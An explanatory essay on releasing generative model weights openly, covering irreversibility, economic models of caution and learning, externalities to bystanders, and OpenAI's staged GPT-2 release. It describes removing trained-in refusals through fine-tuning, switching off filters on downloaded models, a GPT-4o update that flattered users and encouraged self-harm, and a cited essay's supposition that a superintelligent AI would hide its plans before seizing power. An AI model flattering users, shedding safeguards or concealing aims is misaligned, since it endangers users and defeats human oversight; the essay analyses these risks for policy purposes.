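# Open release of powerful generative models: the Pandora's box argument and who bears the consequences

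## What open release means and why it is hard to undo

Open release is the publication of a generative AI model for anyone to download. A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce text, images, sound or computer code, and the results of that training are stored as numbers in a set of files. Some companies keep those files on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have put some of theirs on public websites. Copies then spread from computer to computer, and if someone uses one to do harm, the person harmed will usually be a stranger to the developer. The debate is over whether that risk is a reason to withhold some models, and who bears the consequences when a developer publishes anyway. Critics of open release often invoke Pandora, who in Greek myth opened a container of evils and could not put them back.

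### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, a little at a time, until the model's output comes close to what the training examples call for. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as the numbers that represent a model's knowledge. Reading the weights reveals almost nothing about what the model will do, but anyone who loads them onto a large enough computer can run the model without asking anyone, and can alter it. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, and closed if users can reach it only through a service its developer controls.

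The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further to change what it does. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts, or a publisher might fine-tune one on a language the developer neglected. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that fine-tuning needs little data and computing power compared with the original training. People who could never have built the model can therefore still alter it. Some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them, but the altered model stays on the developer's service.

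Developers train some safeguards against misuse into the model, mainly by teaching it to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as input and output filters, usage monitoring, and account bans. When a developer publishes the weights, only the trained-in safeguards come with them.

### From in-house use to a public download

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels. A fully closed model is available only to the organisation that made it. With gradual or staged access, the developer gives more people access over time. Hosted access is typically through a web page, while cloud or API access lets other programs send requests to the model. The last two levels are downloadable access and full openness. Downloading a model gives outsiders its weights, whereas using a hosted model gives them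 only its output.

A model can be released at several levels of openness at once. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered both through its website, DreamStudio, and as a download. Closing the website would not have affected the downloaded copies. Whether a model can be recalled, meaning that access to it is ended after it is already in use, therefore depends on the most open channel through which it was released.

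People often misleadingly call any downloadable model "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves "fully open" for a release that includes the source code, training data and documentation as well as the weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* similarly warns that public availability does not necessarily amount to meaningful openness. Many developers publish the weights but withhold much of the rest. This matters a good deal to a scientist who wants to know what a model learned from, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to run it. An open-weight release can therefore carry most of the risk of full openness while giving researchers less to work with.

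### What a developer can do after finding a danger

If a developer learns after launch that its closed model gives dangerous help, it can switch every user of its service to a corrected or earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI can publish an improved gpt-oss, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one.

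A filter is a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. The developer of a closed model can tighten its filter without retraining the model, which makes the filter quicker to change. Developers can also publish filters with open weights, and Casper and colleagues consider this very valuable because many users will be glad to have one. But anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch the filter off.

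The developer of a closed model can search traffic for signs of misuse, check who its customers are, and ban those who break the rules, because every request passes through computers that it or its partners control. CBS News reports a 2026 case in which people had used Anthropic's Claude models in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Anthropic said that it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own hardware, there would have been no accounts to ban, and the activity would quite possibly have gone undetected.

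A developer can withdraw a closed model by switching off the service. A developer that has released open weights can delete its own upload and ask other sites to remove their copies, as some developers have done. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, but copies that people have already downloaded still work.

After release, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights, and these are not secure. Anyone who has the weights can, with enough effort, remove the refusals trained into them, so Casper and colleagues expect that training a model to resist tampering will only make this harder. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the European think tank CFG, cites research in which people accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often failed to show the change.

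Developers therefore need to reduce the risks before release. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model has less dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues judge the results so far to be mixed. The effects of filtering out whole fields of science seem to last fairly well, but the effects of filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, do not. A developer can also use staged release, offering the model in steps and checking for surprises between them, while it can still change its plans.

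### Recall, enforcement and observation

The phrase "open release cannot be undone" loosely covers three separate facts: the developer cannot recall the copies, cannot enforce safeguards on the people who run them, and cannot observe what those people do. All three are usually true together, but not always, and this depends largely on the size of the model.

Solaiman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, or about $200,000 of hardware before the cost of servers. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1, with 8 billion weights, ran on a personal computer. Few private users will buy the hardware for the large model. They are more likely to use it through a hosting company, which can filter requests, keep records and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model does. Some enforcement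 and observation are therefore still possible, but by firms that may have no dealings with the developer. The developer still cannot recall the model, because a user whom one host turns away can go to another, or rent the processors and run the model themselves.

When someone runs a small model on a private computer, all three kinds of control are lost at once. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that small models, those with fewer than 10 billion weights, made up about three quarters of the downloads it tracked. Small models tend to be less capable, which is somewhat reassuring, though CFG cautions that size is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

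Without a way to observe how released models are used, nobody can say with much confidence whether a given release did more harm or good. The closest available measure of use is the download count on Hugging Face, the main public site for model weights. Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 language models there from November 2023 to March 2026. They give the total as 2.04 billion downloads in their comparison of regions and as over 3 billion for all the models they tracked. Even an agreed total would be a poor measure of use, because these figures count any request for a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night counts hundreds of times a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to all its customers counts once. Lambert and Brand argue that the trends are still sound because other measures move in step with them.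 That is a fair defence of using downloads to rank models, but the counts don't show how many people use a model or what they use it for.

Harm from open-weight models is no easier to count. In mid-2025, CFG observed that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of these models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety because there is so little tracking. The warning is reasonable, but the benefits are also poorly measured. CFG found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and had to infer the benefit from research on open science and ordinary open-source software.

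### Why people want open weights

Open models often appeal to businesses because of their price. Fortune (2026) reports that American companies have begun to look at Chinese open-weight models because they cost less, leave more room for fine-tuning and offer greater control, including some assurance that a supplier is not training a competing product on the customer's data. Open models can also protect privacy, since a hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to anyone.

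Open weights also make users independent of the supplier. The developer of a closed model can change it, raise its price or retire it, and customers have to accept the result. A local copy stays the same for as long as its owner keeps it, which Solaiman and colleagues count among the main advantages of local hosting. For many users, the permanence that worries critics of open release is therefore a large part of an open-weight model's value.

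Open release matters especially to scientists, who need to be able to repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the most capable of its day. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for signs that researchers had used a language model. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Chinese families, above all Alibaba's Qwen, accounted for 60.5% of the open-weight use in those papers, and researchers at Chinese institutions were much more likely than others to choose an open-weight model. Dunivin does not read the 44.0% as a conversion to open science, and cost, language and local availability may explain as much of the growth as principle does.

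Commercial use of open-weight models has risen fast in 2026, at least by one measure. Vercel, an American cloud company, runs a gateway through which software developers send requests to many firms' models, and it measures the traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Open-weight models handled 11% of those tokens in April and 56% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the share had passed 70%. Their share of spending on the gateway was smaller, at 14% in August and about a quarter in the later figures. Cadena 3's *Jev se convierte en el modelo de IA más adoptado de Vercel* also reports the later figures, but notes that a single gateway gives a limited view and may understate the use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Fortune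 wrote in August that those two companies still dominated what American businesses buy. This evidence suggests that a great deal of cheap, high-volume work now runs on open-weight models, and that the most expensive work mostly does not.

### The chain from developer to bystander

Several parties may be involved between the decision to publish a model and an eventual harm. The developer trains the model and releases the weights. A modifier fine-tunes it and often publishes the result as a new model. Many modifiers have ordinary reasons, but Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models altered specifically to disable the safeguards. A hosting site stores the files for download, as Hugging Face does, or runs the model for paying customers. The user uses the model to produce output. A bystander is anyone affected by that output who had no part in these steps, such as a woman whose face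 appears in a fabricated photograph or a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an attack.

The developer of a closed model often also modifies and hosts it, so an injured person at least knows where to complain. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models more often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently in different countries, and that this makes it harder to establish who is accountable. The developer is usually easy to identify, but it may be able to say truthfully that a second party removed the safeguards and a third did the harm. Both of those parties may be anonymous.

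When a decision harms people who took no part in it, economists call the harm an externality. The textbook case is factory smoke, where the neighbours can at least see the source. Someone harmed with an open-weight model may never find out which model was used, and any legal remedy depends on tracing the harm back to someone who can pay.

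## The argument from irreversibility and the argument from learning

According to the Pandora's box argument, or argument from irreversibility, a developer should meet a higher standard before an open release because it cannot recall the weights afterwards. Many who favour open release accept that recall is impossible but reply with the argument from learning, according to which people prepare for a danger only after they have seen it, so withholding a model mostly postpones the preparation. Economists worked out much of the reasoning behind both arguments long before generative AI existed, when they asked whether to build on wild land.

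### Why a final decision calls for more caution

The argument from irreversibility runs as follows.

1. Nobody can recall weights once other people have downloaded them (empirical).
2. At the time of release, the developer does not know for certain whether the model can do serious harm (empirical).
3. A developer that waits will learn more about the danger (empirical).
4. The harm, if it came, would be large compared with the benefit lost by waiting (empirical).
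5. Anyone making a decision that they cannot reverse should count the lost chance to change course as a cost (a principle of rational choice).

If all five hold, the bar for publishing weights should be higher than for a release the developer can withdraw, though some models will still clear it.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, set out the principle about irreversible decisions. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate their model with two periods. A planner who preserves the land in the first period can wait for news about the consequences of development, then build if the news is good and keep the land if it is bad. A planner who builds at once receives the same news but can no longer use it. Quasi-option value is the value of the news to the planner who waited. It equals the expected value of preserving the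 land when news will arrive before the next decision, minus the expected value when no news will arrive. It is never negative, because a planner can always ignore the news. A planner who leaves it out of the calculation is therefore too inclined to build.

In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher treat irreversibility as reducing the benefits of acting, which the planner then weighs against the costs in the usual way. A permanent decision can therefore still be right. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a separate requirement alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. This matters for AI because a developer that shelves a model without testing it gives up the benefits and may learn nothing.

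### The unilateralist's curse

Caution also becomes more important as the number of developers grows. Suppose ten developers have trained similar models and publishing any of them would be a mistake. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. More generally, if *N* agents each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

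The curse can arise even among unbiased agents who want what is best for everyone. In the model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. The agent with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. The problem is milder for actions that people can undo.

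The figure of 40% assumes that the developers' errors are independent, which is unlikely. Developers read the same research and often run the same published tests, so if one misses a danger, the others may well miss it too. If all ten always erred together, the chance of a mistaken release would be 5%, so the real figure is probably between 5% and 40%. But when errors are correlated, a developer can no longer use its rivals' restraint as a warning.

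Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their evidence, defer to the group, or require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act whenever it estimates that the value of acting is above zero. Each of two agents should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error. In practice, a developer about to publish should ask why nobody else has.

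*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the original paper, quotes Bostrom and colleagues as admitting that history does not clearly favour their principle. People who acted alone have sometimes been right. The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which any member of a group can block a good plan, so the most pessimistic member decides. The curse is therefore a good reason for developers to consult one another before a release, but not to give each of them a veto.

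### Learning from what people can see

The argument from learning also has five premises.

1. Nobody can foresee many of a technology's effects before people use it widely (empirical).
2. Governments, companies and the public seldom prepare for a danger until someone has demonstrated it (empirical).
3. An early demonstration with a weaker model does less harm than a late one with a stronger model (empirical).
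4. After a demonstration, people can prepare well enough to prevent much of the later harm (empirical).
5. A smaller harm now is worth accepting to avoid a larger harm later (a value judgement).

If these premises hold, withholding a model sacrifices some safety as well as the model's other benefits. The value judgement is harder to justify than it looks, because the demonstration may harm different people from those it protects. The premises also support only demonstrating a danger, which a developer may be able to do without publishing the weights, through a hosted service or by publishing test results.

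In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the difficulty behind the argument. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, it is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma is a strong objection to waiting for complete knowledge, because people cannot learn some of the effects in advance. But Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct easily, and open release fits that advice badly because the period of easy control ends when the developer publishes the weights.

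OpenAI has made the best-known case for learning through release, which it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), it argued that deploying a series of gradually stronger systems gives people and institutions time to understand them and adapt. In another post that year, *Our approach to AI safety*, it wrote that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory, and that offering models through its own services let it monitor misuse and respond to it. The policy was thus a defence of hosted models, which OpenAI could correct or withdraw, and anyone who cites it in favour of open weights cannot rely on the part of the argument that depends on this control.

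A separate tradition comes from computer security. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a good cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Open-source programmers extended the idea to software in general, arguing that if everyone can read the code, more people will find its flaws and the maintainers can fix them for everyone. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who founded Creative Commons, rejects the comparison between open-source software and open weights in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. He compares open weights to a bomb with no way to defuse it, and notes that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country the bomb.

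Lessig's comparison is too strong for most models released so far, and he grants that the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk. Still, the software analogy is weak, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, and the developer cannot correct copies already in use. The analogy works better for defence, since people can use an open model to find and fix flaws in other software. But AI also helps attackers. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing and so has a stake in the subject, observes that working out a vulnerability from its published fix used to take time and skill and now takes little more than a language model.

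*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the claim that people prepare for a threat only after seeing it demonstrated. It cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the Hugging Face incident as cases in which the public resisted preparing and then reacted strongly. It argues that the same pattern would limit the damage from AI-assisted terrorism. On this view, AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first such attack will probably be small, and governments will ban open weights before a large one.

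This prediction rests on a few well-chosen cases, and there are counterexamples. Companies and governments repaired a great deal of software before 1 January 2000 without waiting for the millennium bug to cause damage. The essay also acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. It expects no warning at all from a superintelligent AI trying to seize power, because such an AI would hide its plans until it was ready. A ban would also come too late to recall the copies people already held. Those copies would be of the weaker model, but fine-tuning can make an old model more capable than it was at release.

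### A worked example over two periods

Invented numbers make the two arguments easier to compare. Suppose that a model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The probability that it is dangerous is 0.2, and a dangerous model causes harm of 90 if it is still available in the second period. The table gives the expected value of four courses of action, without discounting the second period. The last column shows what the developer gains if it receives all the benefit and bears none of the harm.

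| Course of action | Expected value to society | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights; nobody adapts | 20 − 18 = 2 | 20 |
| Publish the weights; the demonstration lets society halve the harm | 20 − 9 = 11 | 20 |
| Wait one period for tests that reveal any danger | 0 + 8 = 8 | 8 |
| Release with the power of recall | 10 + 8 = 18 | 18 |

Publishing brings 20 in benefits and an expected harm of 0.2 × 90 = 18. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit. The developer then releases the model only if it is safe, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A release with recall adds the first period's 10 to this 8, assuming that use reveals the danger in time for the developer to withdraw the model.

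The example also shows how Arrow and Fisher's correction changes a decision. If no tests were possible, a developer that waited would face a second-period release worth 10 − 18 = −8, so it would never release, and waiting would be worth 0. A developer that overlooked the tests would therefore compare 2 with 0 and publish. Taking the tests into account raises the value of waiting to 8, so the developer would wait. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, which is 8.

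Whether waiting is better than publishing depends on whether people can learn from tests what they would learn from release, and on how far society can adapt. If society cannot adapt at all, waiting is better as long as the tests catch more than five in every eight dangerous models. If the tests are perfect, publishing is better only if the demonstration lets society prevent more than a third of the harm.

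The choice between publishing and withholding is often a false one because recall beats all the other options. An advocate of open weights can fairly object that a hosted model is worth less to its users than a downloaded one. Even if it is worth only half as much, a developer that hosts the model for the first period, and publishes it in the second if no danger has appeared, still produces 5 + 8 = 13, more than the 11 from publishing at once with successful adaptation.

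### What tests can teach

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that requires development from learning that does not. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. Biologists who want to know whether wild plants have medicinal uses can study the plants, and would learn nothing by clearing the land. If only development can supply the information, the case for some development becomes stronger, but not necessarily for a lot of it, because one exploratory well may reveal almost as much as a whole oil field.

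In a laboratory, testers can measure many of the dangers people fear from AI models. They can give a model a computer system to attack, or remove its safeguards and see what it will explain about pathogens. They have more difficulty measuring how people will behave. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives the example of schools, where a test might show that generative AI makes students' work harder to assess but not how students and teachers would adjust over several years. He argues that pre-release testing works better when the process under test stays the same after release, as it often does with medicines and building materials.

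A hosted release could reveal much of what Gans says a laboratory cannot, since students behave much the same whether a model is hosted or downloaded. Only an open release can show what strangers do with weights they are free to alter, but this is the activity the developer is least able to observe. Society bears the full consequences of the experiment but gets only part of the data, usually from cases that end in visible disaster.

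### What the formal models conclude

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a disaster), and some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there will be none. In the main example, people initially put the chance of disaster at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. Under the model's updating rule, ten years without a disaster lower the 20% to about 13%.

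A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance that the disaster strikes at that moment, multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back and by the value of everything the sector would then lose. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up, with the least dangerous sectors going first. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay sacrifices little when the benefits are growing so quickly. If the potential damage is small, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

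These durations are not forecasts for AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret the results with caution. The example starts with two equally productive technologies, so early adopters gain almost nothing, and it puts the damage at one to five times a sector's output. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that people learn at the same rate however many sectors have switched. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can often recognise misuse without widespread adoption.

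Gans changes that assumption. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so without adoption nothing is learned. If adoption is reversible, a planner should adopt fully whenever *b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* is positive. Here *b* is the benefit in each period, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, *μ* the probability that it is harmful, and *δ* the weight on the second period. With a benefit of 10, damage of 40, a 30% probability of harm and a weight of 0.9, the planner expects to lose 2 in the first period but gain a weighted 6.3 in the second from having learned whether the technology is harmful.

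Gans compares this learning by doing with the kind that Acemoglu and Lensman assume, which he calls lab learning. The next table shows how the chance to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. A planner is optimistic if, before learning anything, they expect the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
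| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

The surprising case is the pessimist who adopts faster even though adoption is irreversible. This result depends on adopting a little at a time, which limits how much it can support open release. The pessimist tries the technology in a small part of the economy, accepts that this part may be stuck with it, and uses what they learn to decide about the rest. Someone who publishes weights cannot limit downloads to 5% of the world. If adoption in Gans's model had to be all or nothing, the pessimist would learn only after there was nothing left to decide, and the lesson would be useful only if people could also reduce the damage. Adaptation therefore matters a great deal for open weights.

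*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer that learns both as it scales up a technology and as time passes, but can never scale back down. The developer may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. The policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may expand in each period and which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a related result with a tax on risky research and a fixed limit on experimentation. A speed limit is easy to picture for a hosted service, which can admit more users each month. With published weights, a regulator could apply the limit only before release, by restricting how capable a model may be when its weights come out.

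Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be. They consider the 2023 call for a pause on the largest AI experiments premature in hindsight, because people had learned a great deal from stronger systems, which had not caused significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the breach of Hugging Face.

### The developer's gain and the bystander's loss

The analysis so far has assumed that whoever decides on the release cares equally about everyone it affects. The last column of the worked example instead shows a developer that collects the benefit and bears none of the harm. This developer gets 20 from publishing, whether or not society adapts, compared with 18 from a release with recall and 8 from waiting, so it publishes in every case. It would publish even if it knew for certain that the model was dangerous, because the harm of 90 falls on other people.

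When firms bear only part of the damage from a new technology, the rest is an externality. Acemoglu and Lensman find that such firms adopt the technology too quickly, and may adopt it across sectors in the wrong order. Spreading disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. They propose either a tax equal to the expected damage that a firm does not bear or a temporary ban on the technology in the most dangerous sectors. Both are difficult to apply to a model that anyone can run in any sector without telling the developer.

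The assumption that the developer collects all the benefit is unrealistic, especially when the weights are free, because most of the value goes to users. Gans notes that economists usually worry about the opposite problem, that innovation spreads too slowly because inventors capture too little of its value. A company that can earn more by selling hosted access may withhold a safe model. Its private incentives then favor too little release, and it may be hard to tell whether it cites safety out of concern or to protect sales. An observer cannot tell from the decision alone whether a release was reckless or a refusal was responsible.

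One response is to make the developer pay for the harm after it happens. In the example, a developer would prefer waiting to publishing only if it expected to bear more than two thirds of the harm. Gans concludes in separate work that legal liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. That conclusion gives less support to an open-weight developer, because harm from a downloaded model is hard to trace.

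### Release as an experiment on society

Expected values don't reflect whether the people exposed to a risk agreed to the risk. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that if society can discover a technology's effects only by introducing it, its introduction is an experiment and the people it affects are the subjects. His paper *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) adapts the principles of medical ethics into sixteen conditions for such an experiment.

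- Avoiding harm: there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge; someone monitors the effects; the experimenters are able and willing to adapt or stop; they contain the risks as far as they reasonably can; they scale up deliberately; they keep the design flexible and avoid locking society in; and they do not undermine society's resilience.
- Doing good: people can reasonably expect social benefits, and it is clear who is responsible for what.
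- Respecting autonomy: the subjects know about the experiment; a democratically legitimate body approves it; the subjects can influence it; and they can withdraw.
- Justice: vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, or receive extra protection or a particular benefit; hazards and benefits fall fairly; and any harm is reversible or brings compensation.

A hospital can ask each patient for consent before a trial, but nobody can ask everyone a new technology might affect. The nearest substitute on van de Poel's list is approval by a democratic body. Closed models usually lack such approval too, because companies generally decide for themselves when to launch them, so the lack of consent is not specific to open release.

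Open release does worse on the conditions about monitoring, stopping and withdrawal. A woman who never uses an image generator cannot stop a stranger from using one on her photographs. If she is harmed, the developer cannot end the experiment, and she may never find anyone to compensate her. The distribution of hazards is also a problem, because the benefits of open weights go largely to people with the skills and equipment to use them, while the hazards can reach anyone who appears in photographs, has a bank account or depends on a hospital. This may be unfair even if open release has a high expected value for society as a whole.

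### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers often defend a release by saying that a rival would soon have published something similar. This claim about replaceability requires a prediction about other people's decisions. A claim about marginal risk instead compares the model with what is already available, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss.

The worked example shows that the objection can be correct. Suppose the developer waits and its tests reveal a danger, but a rival still publishes a dangerous model at the start of the second period. If *q* is the chance of this, waiting is worth 8 − 16*q*, which is less than the 2 from publishing when *q* exceeds 37.5%. With nine rivals who each have an independent 5% chance of making this mistake, *q* is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, so waiting and publishing are worth almost the same even though each rival is quite reliable.

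But the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. If ten developers each expect the others to publish, all ten may publish models they would have held back had they trusted one another. A developer that has found a danger can also lower *q* by telling its rivals about it, since the rivals in this example publish only by mistake. This would do little to deter a rival that understands the danger and does not care.

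Replaceability also reduces the benefit a developer can claim. If an equally good model will appear next week, releasing this one adds a week of benefits along with a week of harm. If the expected delay is months, the delay may itself be valuable, because people can use the time between a closed model and its first open equivalent to fix weaknesses the model could exploit. The objection is therefore strongest when a near-identical model is about to appear or already has, and much weaker for a developer whose model would be the first of its kind.

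### Withholding and the concentration of power

When a developer withholds a model's weights, only the developer and those it chooses to serve can use the model. *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls open weights the only form of AI that can truly belong to its user, and contrasts a future of "free yeomen" with one of "corporate serfs". Even Lessig, who is alarmed by open weights, told Transformer that open projects may be the only way for AI to reach much of the developing world. Supporters of the July 2026 open letter on open weights add that criminals will obtain such models anyway, so a restriction would mainly keep them from people who want to defend themselves.

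Proponents of the argument from irreversibility usually give this objection too little weight. If a few companies or a government used their exclusive control of AI to entrench themselves, other people might never recover the power they had lost, so withholding a model can also close off options. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies to any permanent loss, whichever decision causes it. In the worked example, waiting is better than publishing without adaptation only if the harm to society from concentrated power is less than 6, and there is no agreed way to estimate that harm.

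Open release is only a partial remedy, however. According to the essay, people with open weights can use a model but cannot build a better one, because that takes more computing power than most organisations have. Open weights therefore spread the use of AI much more widely than control over its development. The supply of open models also depends on a few developers who can stop publishing at any time, although users would keep the models they already had.

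Delaying publication for six months of testing seems a reasonable compromise because the developer eventually gives up its monopoly, but if every new generation of models begins with six months of closed access, closed developers are always six months ahead. In a field that moves this fast, that lead could be worth a great deal. Governments could limit the advantage by requiring developers to give outside researchers early access, or by setting rules on whom a hosted service may turn away. Lessig would prefer a technical solution, such as chips that can shut down a dangerous model or safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but neither was available when he spoke to Transformer.

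## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released the model in steps over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest. The widespread misuse that OpenAI feared did not follow, and people often cite GPT-2 as a reason to doubt later warnings. A hobbyist can now train a model of this quality for less than $100.

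### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The model could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, although OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. On familiar subjects, about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It therefore published a technical paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

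| Date in 2019 | Size released | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | To let researchers experiment while limiting who could soon reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | Research with partners had progressed, and use of this version would inform the decision on the full model |
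| 5 November | 1.5 billion | To help others detect GPT-2's output, and to complete a test case of staged release |

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It did not announce these stages then, and MIT Technology Review describes staged release as a change of position in May. That month OpenAI also began sharing the two larger versions privately with selected partners. It consulted other organisations throughout but made each decision itself.

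OpenAI could not recall any version of GPT-2 once it was out, so staging the release only let it choose whether to release the next larger version. This method works if misuse of a small model gives warning of misuse of a larger one. It would miss a danger that appears only when a model becomes good enough to be worth misusing.

### What the partners and OpenAI tested

Four research institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed its news stories. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

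The Cornell researchers then compared three sizes of the model. The full model's stories scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. According to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the researchers surveyed readers of the three models' stories on three different dates, and the first round had 125 people for each version of the story. With groups of that size, a gap of 0.19 could easily be chance. The survey also measured belief in a single article, whereas OpenAI's main fear was that the model would make false articles cheap to produce in large numbers.

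The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The fine-tuned models could produce propaganda for each. This showed that an extremist group could misuse GPT-2, but not that it would gain much by doing so. Such groups already had people to write their propaganda, and a study of marginal risk would have compared the models with those writers.

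Of the other two partners, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's output after someone had fine-tuned the model. OpenAI also built its own detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's text from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector identified about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

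The difference matters because people write most posts on an ordinary website. Suppose a machine wrote 1% of a million posts, and a detector misclassifies 5% of machine posts and 5% of human posts. It will flag 9,500 machine posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts will be human. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would flag 9,990 machine posts and 990 human ones. OpenAI concluded that platforms would have to combine detectors with human judgment and information about where a text came from.

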